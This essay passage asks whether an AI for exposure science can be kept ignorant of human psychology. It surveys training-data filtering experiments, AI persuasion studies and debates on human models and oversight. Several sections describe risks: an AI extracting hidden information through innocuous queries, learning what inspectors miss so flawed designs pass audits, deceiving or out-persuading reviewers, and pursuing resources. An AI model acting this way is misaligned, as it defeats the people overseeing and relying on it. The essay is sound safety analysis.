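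The operators could refuse such odd questions, but ordinary ones can reveal the same information. One heater might give off a gas from midnight to 3 a.m. and another from midnight to 4 a.m. If the gas clears quickly, the difference between the two doses again shows how many people are in bedrooms between 3 and 4. An AI that compares thousands of realistic designs could collect enough of these differences to work out much of the timetable without asking a suspicious question.

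Answering only "safe" or "unsafe" slows the leak but doesn't stop it. The AI could adjust the concentration after each answer and find the number of people in bedrooms with about ten questions, since ten yes-or-no answers distinguish 1,024 possibilities. Random noise would protect individuals, but the AI could still learn the population's habits, as with the noisy averages of cotinine. It can also learn more than timetables. If the simulated people change their routines in hot weather, the AI can ask about the same design at two temperatures and learn a rule for how they respond to heat.

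Limiting the number of questions would be more effective. The AI could search with fixed defaults and submit its ten best designs, which people would then test in the simulator. If they told it only which design performed best, it would learn at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information, far too little to convey a timetable. The testers could also add scenarios for fishing families and for children who eat soil. But all ten designs might exploit the same gap in the defaults, and the testers would then have to reject them all without telling the AI why.

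## Experiments in withholding a subject from a language model

A default or a sealed simulator limits what an AI can look up about people, but a language model has usually learned a great deal about them from its training text. A developer could prevent this with data filtering, which means removing material on a subject from the training text. Researchers have tried this with medicine, hazardous biology, a programming language and the ways to respond to check in chess.

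### Removing medicine but keeping biology

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to teach language models biology but not medicine. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects, which their models were too small to learn well. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

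Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Rathi and Radford compared two kinds of filter. A document filter discards a whole page if a classifier judges it to be medical, while a token filter removes only the medical words and phrases. For example, an article about hydroponic farming in their data mentions salmonella in one sentence. A document filter has to keep or discard the whole article, but a token filter can delete just the mention of salmonella.

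Passing mentions of medicine are common, and only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens. The document filter flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those were medical, so it threw away a lot of non-medical text. It also left medical phrases scattered through the remaining documents.

The token filter came in two versions, masking and removal. Masking leaves the medical words in the text as context but does not train the model to predict them. This keeps sentences intact, but the model may still learn something from those words. Removal replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never processes them, but this leaves gaps in the text.

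Both versions depend on the classifier that labels the tokens. The best classifier still disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added more labeling errors, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. Filtering that started 40% of the way through training was about a tenth as effective as filtering from the start.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

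For the largest model, token removal caused a "compute slowdown" of more than 7,000 on medical text, compared with about 30 for document filtering. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training. Rathi and Radford worked out the slowdown in three steps:

1. They measured the filtered model's loss on medical articles, which shows how badly it predicts them.
2. They estimated how little compute an ordinary, unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss.
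3. They compared the two amounts of compute.

The 1.8-billion-parameter model therefore predicted medical articles only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the compute.

Even a large slowdown corresponds to a modest difference in loss, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If loss were proportional to compute^(−0.05), with the exponent invented for illustration, a slowdown of 7,000 would mean a loss 7,000^0.05 ≈ 1.56 times as high as without filtering, and a slowdown of 30 would mean a loss 1.19 times as high.

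The exact figure is also uncertain. Rathi and Radford say their models span two orders of magnitude in compute, but a factor of 7,000 is nearly four orders of magnitude. They seem to have extended the curve for unfiltered models well below the smallest one they trained. Still, token filtering outperformed document filtering at every model size, and both methods became more effective as the models grew.

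### Exam scores and strange answers

The filtered models scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and on questions in the style of the U.S. medical licensing exam. Rathi and Radford report no noticeable loss in multiple-choice scores on the retained subjects, although their chart shows that token filtering slightly lowered the score for biology, the subject closest to medicine.

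They also asked the models common health questions and had another language model grade the answers. Token filtering made correct answers at least ten times rarer. The model trained with masking cited bullying, peer pressure and social media when asked how adults usually get botulism. The model trained with removal recommended approaching therapy with empathy when asked whether diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, can be corrected.

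These two answers probably reflect how Rathi and Radford defined medicine. Their definition covered symptoms, treatments, drugs and human physiology but explicitly excluded psychology, psychiatry, public health and epidemiology, so text on those subjects stayed in the training data. The models seem to have drawn on psychology where they lacked medical knowledge, but the published sample has only five questions, so the evidence for this is weak.

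The filtered models could still recognize medical text as a category. After some further training, the token-removal model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it rarely refused ordinary requests. But the filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could perhaps train a STEM AI to decline questions about people in the same way, without first teaching it psychology.

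### How much a model learns from the remaining text

Radford had already seen GPT-2, a language model that he and colleagues at OpenAI built in 2019, learn basic French from short phrases quoted in some of its English training documents. A filter that removed French documents would have missed these phrases, which is one reason Rathi and Radford filtered tokens instead of whole documents.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a study of filters for quality rather than subject, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) added documents with their words in random order to the training data. A model with 330 million parameters, trained for long enough, did better with most of these mixtures than without the shuffled documents. They point out that a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" and "Paris" together. A filter that deletes every explicit statement of a fact may therefore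 leave enough related words near each other for a large model to learn the connection.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured how much of a skill comes from the rest of the training data. In one experiment, they trained chess models only on games without any checks. At the first check in a new game, these models ranked the move actually played as the top legal reply in 65% to 68% of games. Models trained on ordinary games did so in 68% to 71%.

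The models had not learned the rule that a player must respond to check. Another experiment trained a model on games with checks but never on predicting the replies, much as in masking. The model gave about half of its probability to moves that ignored the check. It had learned from the rest of chess which replies were good, but not that a reply was required.

Marosi and Antal also tried keeping a share, f, of the training examples for the replies. For models with equal skill on the rest of the game, the odds of a legal reply were

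odds = f × (odds with all the examples) + (1 − f) × (odds with none).

Early in training, the odds of a legal reply with no examples were about 13% of the odds with all of them. As the models improved, this fell to about 1.5%. The table applies these ratios to two hypothetical models that make a legal reply 90% and 99% of the time with all the examples.

| Examples kept | Weaker model | Stronger model |
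|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 99% |
| A tenth | 66% | 92% |
| None | 54% | 60% |

With a perfect filter, the stronger model falls further behind its unfiltered equivalent, which is consistent with Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering works better at larger scale. But a filter that lets a tenth of the examples through reduces the stronger model's skill only a little. Leaks therefore matter more as models improve, at least for a skill like this one. The formula predicted the chess results closely, but for most other skills Marosi and Antal had to fit additional numbers to the data.

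The chess models also caught up quickly when Marosi and Antal restored the missing examples. The models needed less than 1% of the data that a new model would need, or 3% to 7.5% including some preparatory training. To check whether the models would learn any new rule this quickly, Marosi and Antal taught them an arbitrary rule of equal difficulty, which took 2.4 to 16 times as much data as the real one. They found a similar reduction in the data needed when they restored the programming language Rust to the training of a model with 7 billion parameters.

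### Inferring a fact that no document states

A model can also work out a withheld fact from evidence spread over many documents. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 extra training on the distances and directions between known cities and places with names like "City 50337". One of these places was Paris, but no training example identified it, and every known city was at least 2,000 km away. When asked for the places' real names, the model gave the right city 56% of the time on average. It could also often pick out a typical food, which required inferring the country first.

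In another test, the models trained only on the results of single coin flips. The coin landed heads 70% of the time for some models and 80% for others. The researchers could identify the coin from the probabilities the models gave when asked about it, for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. A learner has to combine at least 122 flips to distinguish the two coins with 90% confidence.

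The ability was unreliable, and the models did poorly at identifying a mixture of two unnamed mathematical functions. Treutlein and colleagues thought that the models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences in situations that matter for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and developers have since released much stronger models, so that judgment may be out of date.

Later work has extended these results. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites an experiment in which models could describe the behavior their training examples taught them, and evidence that models absorb more information from sources that have proved reliable. Knowing whom to believe is part of understanding people, but a "source" in such experiments can be just a tag attached to a statement.

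The city test has an important limit as evidence about human psychology, because GPT-3.5's training text already described Paris and the model only had to match the distances to it. A model with no psychology in its training text would have no concept of embarrassment to match to a gap in a diet survey, and would have to develop the concept from the data, which is much harder. The chess models did something closer to this when they ranked replies to a check without having been trained on any, but they had the full rules of piece movement to build on.

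### Retraining and information in the prompt

Filtering a subject out of the training data makes it harder to restore than trying to erase it after training does. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text with potentially dangerous biology removed. Their stronger filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training set. The models still lacked most of the knowledge after 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas earlier safeguards usually failed within several hundred steps. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

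Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed one class of proteins from the training data of models that process protein sequences instead of words. Retraining on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for about $80 of computing, even in the largest models. *DETER* (2026) withheld medical knowledge by both filtering the training data and actively suppressing medical learning during training. This made the knowledge substantially harder to restore than filtering alone did, in models of up to a billion parameters.

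Resistance to retraining matters most when a stranger can get hold of the model. A STEM AI's developer does not want to teach it psychology, so what it can learn from its users is a more pressing problem. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered questions on the withheld subject well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A STEM AI with a search tool could read a psychology textbook in the same way. Even without a search tool, it could learn some psychology from an engineer who mentions in a prompt that her manager rejected the last design because he was afraid of looking wasteful.

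O'Brien and colleagues blocked this use of the prompt with circuit breaking, further training that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. The block failed when they both retrained the model and put a passage in the prompt. Circuit breaking also requires examples of the forbidden subject, so a developer who used it on the STEM AI would have to train the model on some psychology.

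### Why psychology may be harder to remove than medicine

No one seems to have published an experiment that removes human psychology from a model and keeps exposure science. The medical experiment doesn't test this, because Rathi and Radford left both psychology and epidemiology in the training text.

Medicine has a fairly distinct vocabulary. Words such as "catheter" rarely appear in a physics article, but "wants", "forgot" and "agreed" can appear almost anywhere. If more than three quarters of educational web pages contain some medical tokens, the share that mentions what people think or want is probably higher. A filter strict enough to catch every such mention could remove much of the language the model needs to read instructions.

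O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, but not for broad tendencies such as writing toxic text. Psychology includes both specialized and everyday knowledge. A filter could remove the results of a memory experiment, which appear in a few papers. But novels, court reports and advice columns show that people hide what embarrasses them, often without stating it.

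Exposure science adds another problem because some of its sentences are about both exposure and the withheld subject. In the invented sentence "Parents kept toddlers off the lawn because they feared the spray," a token filter could delete the last five words and keep the behavior. But "Adults under-report sweets" is both a correction that an assessor needs and a clue that people conceal things. Deleting it would lead the AI to underestimate what people eat. No word filter would catch the habits that show up in blood chemistry.

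Coded diaries and tables of intake rates avoid most of the language problem because they contain few words about thoughts or feelings. A developer could remove all ordinary writing about people and supply exposure data only in this form. Whether the model could then work out anything about minds from the codes is an open question.

### A test that would separate the two

Researchers could answer that question by training four models of the same size, with the same compute:

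| | Psychology kept | Psychology removed |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure data kept | A | B |
| Exposure data removed | C | D |

The most important comparison is between B and D, which differ only in whether they trained on diaries, intake tables and similar records. If both then took a test of understanding minds, the share of the missing ability that the exposure data restored would be

(score of B − score of D) / (score of A − score of D).

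With invented scores of 80% for A, 32% for B and 25% for D, the share is 7 / 55, or about 13%. The researchers would also need to check that B can still estimate doses and rank products by exposure about as well as A, because if it can't, the filter has removed part of exposure science too.

Researchers could test the model with tasks that measure theory of mind, which *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) defines as the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs and desires to oneself and others. A common task involves a false belief. For example, a woman finds a closed bag labeled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and the model has to say what she thinks is inside. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 solved about as many false-belief tasks as six-year-old children do.

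Researchers disagree about whether a good score demonstrates theory of mind, partly because small changes to the test can make a model fail. For example, if the bag is transparent, the woman can see the popcorn, but models have often given the wrong answer. Telling the model that she can see through the bag fixes many of these errors, which suggests that some came from misunderstanding transparent bags rather than people's beliefs. The test could therefore pair each closed bag with a transparent one, explain what transparency means, and give credit only when the model gets both right. A model that guessed between the two foods would get 25% of pairs right, and one that always repeated the label would get none.

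Model B might still fail because the word "thinks" never appeared in its training data, so a second test could use diary codes instead of sentences. Suppose each record shows whether a bus was running and whether the person had received a cancellation notice. The notices are always correct in the training records, but in the test someone receives a false one, and the model has to predict whether that person goes to the bus stop. A model could pass by using a simple rule about notices, so the researchers would also need messages that have no connection to buses in the training records, such as a phone call from a neighbor.

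A fifth model could train on scrambled exposure data, with each day's events in random order and personal traits assigned to the wrong people. If it scored as well as model B, B's gain would come from the extra codes and numbers rather than from the patterns in people's behavior. Marosi and Antal used the arbitrary chess rule for a similar purpose.

The researchers could then give B and D small amounts of psychology text and measure how much each needs to reach A's score. B might score no better than D at first but need only a tenth as much text. That would mean the exposure data had prepared B to learn about minds, which the first tests did not detect.

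The main practical obstacle is model size. Rathi and Radford could use medical exams only with their 1.8-billion-parameter models because the smaller ones scored too poorly even without filtering. False-belief tasks may require even larger models, and if A scores no better than chance, comparing B with D is meaningless. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, so an experiment of that size is feasible, but nobody knows whether those models would be large enough for false-belief tasks.

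## Whether behavioral data amount to a model of human minds

None of the data described so far amount to a model of a mind, which is the fourth grade of behavioral knowledge. The table gives the highest grade that each kind of data contains and the part of the data that comes closest to describing what people think or want.

| Kind of data | Highest grade | Closest it comes to a mind |
|---|---|---|
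| Time diaries | Response rule (less time outdoors on smoggy days) | Written descriptions of activities, which may include a reason |
| Simulated diaries | Slightly beyond a response rule | Needs such as hunger, but no beliefs |
| Diet surveys | Response rule (a message about fat lowers reported fat intake) | Gaps between what people report and what they eat |
| Mouthing and product use | Individual record | Whether users follow a label |
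| Job-exposure matrices | Behavioral statistic | Ratings of how stressful jobs are |
| Cohorts and registers | Individual record | Survey answers about personality or wanting a child |
| Blood, urine and medical images | Individual record | Smokers who say they don't smoke |
| Sewage | Behavioral statistic | Drug use that peaks at weekends |
| Poison center records | Individual record | A code for intention |
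| Default scenarios | Behavioral statistic | Nothing |

These grades describe the data, and a learner might infer more than the data contain. A critic of STEM AI could therefore argue as follows:

1. Exposure and health data contain knowledge of human behavior.
2. A capable learner can work out how minds work from knowledge of behavior.
3. A system that knows how minds work can manipulate people.
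4. So a STEM AI with these data could manipulate people, and withholding psychology from it achieves nothing.

The premise about behavior is true, but the premises about inferring minds and about manipulation are both doubtful.

### Two definitions of a human model

Even a STEM AI without exposure factors would pick up a few facts about behavior. Toxicologists mostly test chemicals that people make and use, so a list of tested substances contains hints about industry and housework. In the "Implicit Human Models" section of *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant accept that even tasks seemingly unrelated to people reveal a little about human motives. A puzzle, for instance, contains clues about its designer.

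Whether such leaks matter depends on what counts as a human model. The essay's opening definition is broad enough to include a table of water intake, but Kumar and Garrabrant narrow it a few paragraphs later. They distinguish what people would want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approving a design that looks good after a short inspection. They write that human models concern the procedures, and give the example of a machine learning system that accurately predicts whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome.

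A table of water intake doesn't predict anyone's approval, so it falls outside the narrower definition. A record of who buys bottled water is harder to classify, because a purchase is a kind of approval and economists routinely infer preferences from purchases. Most of the essay's arguments concern models of approval or psychology. Exposure data therefore violate the rule as first stated, but don't by themselves create the dangers the rule is meant to prevent.

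### From behavior to minds

A learner can't infer a motive that makes no difference to the recorded behavior. Suppose that 60% of the parents who take a child to the park on summer evenings go because the child asks, and 40% because a doctor recommended exercise. Both groups go on 80% of dry evenings (all figures are invented). Each visit recorded in the diaries is equally likely under either motive, so the odds between the two motives are still 60 to 40 after a thousand visits. A more intelligent learner would do no better with the same diaries.

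Wet evenings could reveal one. If the parents following a doctor's advice go on 60% of wet evenings and the others on 20%, a single visit in the rain changes the odds to

(60 × 0.2) : (40 × 0.6) = 12 : 24,

and the doctor's advice is now twice as likely as the child's request. Data that show the same people in many different circumstances therefore reveal more about motives. But the learner would still know only that some parents go out in the rain and others don't. Unless it had learned about doctors elsewhere, it would have no reason to think of medical advice.

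The register studies fit this. Life2vec needed questionnaire answers as training examples before it could predict personality slightly better than chance, and registers on four million Dutch residents couldn't replace a survey question about wanting a child. The contrary evidence comes from language models that inferred withheld facts, but in the clearest case, where a model inferred that an unnamed city was Paris, its training data already included text about Paris. So the critic's premise is unproven. It is probably false for a system trained on coded diaries alone, and more plausible for one that also has some ordinary writing about people to supply the concepts.

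The data that would help an AI most with manipulation are records of how people reacted when someone tried to influence them. Smog alerts, health messages and warning labels are all attempts at influence, and with enough examples a system could learn which messages work on which groups without having any concept of belief. These data can look harmless because they often identify nobody, as with attendance at an outdoor attraction before and after a smog alert. A list of someone's diagnoses is very private but records no attempt to persuade them. A developer who decided what to withhold by how personal it is would therefore protect the patient's privacy but could still give the AI the data more useful for manipulation.

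### Independent audits

Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that an AI's work is harder to check if the AI models people. They imagine operators who want an AI to design a mass transit system for a new city. The operators first run the AI on data from invented cities, including some very odd ones, and inspect the results. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and figures. This is fairly good evidence that the designs are good if the AI does not model people, but an AI that does may have learned what the inspectors like to see. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the subject, so that a high score no longer shows how much the student knows.

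Suppose that 10% of an AI's possible designs are good and that inspectors approve all of these. If they also approve 5% of the bad ones, the share of approved designs that are good is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 69%.

If the AI knows what the inspectors overlook and gets half of the bad designs past them, the share falls to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 18%.

To fool reviewers, an AI needs information about them, and diaries of hospital workers or films of toddlers provide very little of it. But shared behavioral data can make an audit unreliable even without deception. If reviewers check a new household spray with the same CHAD diaries that the AI used to design it, both will underestimate the exposure of people who now work at home, because those diaries predate the pandemic. The spray would then pass. Developers could reduce this risk by reserving some data for the reviewers, such as newer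 diaries or blood measurements.

Withholding human models doesn't fully solve the original problem either. Operators who reject flawed designs and adjust the system until one passes are also selecting for flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker than during training because it acts less often.

### What could go wrong if developers make a mistake

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about ordinary bugs, and they describe three ways knowledge of people could make a bug worse. One is an objective with the wrong sign. A system that is supposed to satisfy human preferences but does the reverse would be much worse than one that merely fails to solve puzzles. Exposure data raise this concern because a program that maximized dose when it should minimize it could use time diaries, without any psychology, to find the products that reach the most people.

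Another risk is manipulation. A system with a good psychological model could more easily deceive people, hide what it was doing, or break into systems its operators thought were secure. The last risk is that if a system cares about human values, outsiders can gain by threatening what it values. Exposure data add little to this risk because they don't give a system anything to care about.

Kumar and Garrabrant mention two more problems with detailed models of people. A simulation might be conscious and suffer, or parts of it might pursue their own goals, though Kumar and Garrabrant think the second problem adds little risk. EPA's simulated workers have four needs and no beliefs, so they seem far too simple for either problem to arise.

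### How AI persuades people

The best recent evidence on persuasion complicates the premise that knowledge of minds makes manipulation possible. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In three of them, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The table shows how much their agreement shifted relative to the shift among people who had chatted about something nonpolitical.

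| Persuader | Shift in agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching (43 of 56 returned) | 9.7 |
| AI (average of the first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The coaching let debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but did not significantly improve their results.

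The AI won mainly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it did no better than the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limit cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, human and AI, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and humans was not significant.

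False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated with the share of false claims (0.05). Human persuaders who said they relied more on stories, personal values or careful listening than on facts did no better than those who relied on information.

These results suggest that current AI's advantage over human experts comes more from the number of claims it makes than from a deeper understanding of people. They don't show that a system without psychology could persuade anyone. All the AI models in the study had learned from human writing, and even the slowed version matched elite debaters. Choosing a relevant claim also takes some idea of what the other person cares about. And the researchers didn't assign the number of claims at random, so something else that varies with it could explain part of the effect.

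Still, the study gives reason to doubt that ignorance of psychology would make an AI unpersuasive. A STEM AI might make forty technical claims about a solvent in one reply, and a tired reviewer might accept the design because the case looked thorough. Limiting the length of the AI's replies might do more to prevent this than withholding knowledge of psychology, which would do little.

When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. But temporary persuasion is enough for some decisions. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more.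 Neither group gave detectably more when offered another chance to donate four and a half months later, but the charity kept the original donations. Similarly, someone who persuades a regulator to approve a pesticide doesn't need the regulator to stay convinced.

### Inputs from a universe without people

David Dalrymple, an AI researcher known as davidad, has proposed a much stricter standard than Kumar and Garrabrant's. Developers would train a system only on inputs that would be just as likely if a quite different species had built it. His example is a universe where the builders are octopus minds made of organosilicon (compounds of carbon and silicon) and atoms follow the Bohr model, an early and inaccurate picture of them. If the inputs are equally likely in both universes, the AI can't learn from them which universe it is in, however intelligent it is.

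The program must also run without clocks, network access or other sources of information about its surroundings. Davidad thinks this is feasible. He cites 0.2 to 20 memory errors per billion device-hours, and 1 to 3 million device-hours to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Multiplying these gives between 0.0002 and 0.06 errors in the training run, and an occasional random error would carry almost no information about people anyway.

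A system that learns the board game Go by playing against itself meets the standard, and one trained on simulated collisions between randomly shaped objects probably does too. Every kind of data in the table at the start of this section fails, and so do toxicity data, because human livers are no more likely to exist in the octopus universe than human diaries. This standard removes the need to settle how much an AI could infer from behavior, but it also prevents the AI from doing any environmental health research.

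Davidad's standard would also rule out most engineering. One critic pointed out that an AI asked to design a faster processor would need to know how current factories work, what materials are available, and what people want from a processor. Davidad calls the choice a real tradeoff. His standard can make a narrow system truly ignorant of people, but a system can't meet it if it has to judge whether house paint is safe.

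### Giving up human oversight

In a recorded conversation in February 2021, Garrabrant defended the case for avoiding human models against Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind. His main reason had changed by then. He thought that inspectors might, after perhaps twenty years of hard work, learn to tell whether an AI was thinking about physics or about people, but he saw no hope of telling whether an AI thinking about people meant to help or to manipulate them. He therefore considered it safer to treat any thought about people as a warning sign.

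Exposure data weaken this argument, even if they contain no psychology. An AI designing a heater has good reason to consider how many people are asleep at 3 a.m., so inspectors could no longer treat every thought about people as suspicious. They would have to separate thoughts about where people are from thoughts about what people believe. That may be easier than detecting bad intentions, but nobody knows whether inspection tools could do it. This complication seems a more serious drawback of exposure data than anything an AI would learn from a table of water intake.

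Shah's main objection was that avoiding human models means giving up much of human oversight. Commenting on how an AI reached its results, as well as on the results themselves, helps people catch a dangerous method before it causes harm, but it also teaches the AI about them. A developer who wants to avoid this has to reward results alone, and the AI may then reach them by methods that nobody understands. Garrabrant agreed that this was a risk. He thought it was different enough from the risk of manipulation that researchers should work on both. He also thought they had neglected systems without human models.

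Shah also proposed replacing the choice between modeling humans and not modeling them with a scale from 0 to 10. He argued that an AI's place on the scale depends mostly on its task, with physics near the bottom and marketing near the top. Exposure science would be somewhere in between, since it requires a lot of information about what people do but little about how to change their behavior. Assessors can also compare a predicted dose with a measurement in blood, urine or the air, so they can reward correct results without relying on human approval. The two didn't discuss this advantage.

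Both men thought a plan relying on AI without human models was unlikely to work. Shah considered this approach safer for systems somewhat more intelligent than people but more frightening for much more intelligent ones. A system pursuing more resources would have a reason to study the people around it and might quickly learn what it needed.

Hubinger has a related doubt about STEM AI. He thinks the systems that do best at science problems would, in the limit, probably have goals that conflict with people's, such as gaining resources. He hopes training can prevent such goals, and that this is easier when a system doesn't model people, because modeling an agent may make a system more like one. If the training fails, a system's ignorance of psychology offers limited protection, because the system could still harm people through chemistry, and exposure data would help it do so.

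Hubinger also worries that STEM AI, if it succeeds, might produce technology that makes other advanced AI much easier to build but no safer. He suggests that developers could direct STEM AI toward work that might help with safety, such as emulating a whole human brain in a computer. But he is unsure whether this would help, and a brain emulation would be the most complete human model anyone could build.

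### Removing agency instead of knowledge

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* takes the opposite approach to STEM AI. LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit, wants a system that knows as much as possible about the world, including people, but has no goals to use the knowledge for. Its central part, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. The design has three main safeguards:

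- Developers sort the training data into facts and communication acts. A verified measurement counts as a fact. A contested claim enters the data only as a record that someone said it, and the Predictor has to estimate whether it is true.
- The training rewards accurate predictions about a fixed set of data, and never depends on what happens after the Predictor gives an answer. It therefore gives the Predictor no reason to shade an answer to bring about some result.
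- Before the system releases an answer, it estimates how much the answer would raise the risk of a harm that its designers have listed. If the increase is too large, the system declines to answer.

Separating what people say from measured facts would suit diet surveys well. A woman's report that she ate 7 MJ of food would enter the data as something she said, and a doubly labeled water result as a measured fact. To estimate accurately what she really ate, the Predictor might learn that people hide foods they are ashamed of, which is the kind of knowledge a STEM AI's developer wants to keep out of the model.

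The Predictor would need to know a lot of psychology. LawZero expects it to learn how social groups interact, and its safety check has to predict what users will do with an answer. If removing its agency worked, this knowledge would be much less dangerous. If that failed, developers would have a system that understood people well and had goals of its own, which is the case Kumar and Garrabrant most want to avoid. A person could also misuse the Predictor by asking which of twenty arguments would most likely get a pesticide approved. The safety check might block the answer, but only if the designers had listed this kind of harm and the system recognized it. LawZero says that the proposal's assumptions need testing.

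### What remains of the restriction

Any useful set of exposure data breaks both Davidad's standard and Kumar and Garrabrant's broad definition, so the restriction is void under either. This doesn't show that withholding psychology is pointless. It would be pointless only if the AI could recover most of the missing psychology from behavioral data, and no published experiment has shown this. The persuasion study is better support for the case against the restriction, because it suggests that an AI can gain much of its influence from the volume of what it writes. That is a reason to limit what the AI writes as well, but it doesn't make knowledge of people's fears and loyalties any safer.

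On a more moderate view, the restriction still applies, but as a matter of degree. The developer would give the AI the least revealing data that still let it do the job, such as intake tables instead of diaries, or coded diaries without written descriptions. This fits Shah's scale and the way the data vary. However, nobody knows how much psychological knowledge is too much. A toxicologist would want a dose-response curve before setting a limit on a chemical, and no such curve exists here. The chess experiments also suggest that a small leak can restore much of a skill in a strong model, so a limit that worked for one system might fail for its successor.

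The remaining option is to restrict the AI's interaction with people but allow it to use statistics about them. The AI could use data on how much water people drink and when they sleep, but it would not converse with the public, learn from reviewers' approval, or see records of which messages changed people's behavior. It would return a design, an estimated dose and a short technical explanation. This option suits exposure science best, because an assessor needs to know what people do and an AI can calculate a dose without talking to anyone. It also addresses manipulation more directly than a ban on intake tables would.

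The rule has drawbacks too. Reviewers may need a long explanation to find a subtle flaw, but a long explanation is also an opportunity to persuade them. Nor does the rule correct an objective with the wrong sign or errors that the AI and its reviewers share. It is also hard to apply when a product's safety depends on a message, such as the warning on a bathroom spray. People could write the warning themselves, test it on volunteers, and give the AI only the share of users who left the room in time. The AI could then redesign the spray for people who ignore the warning, but it couldn't help improve the warning.
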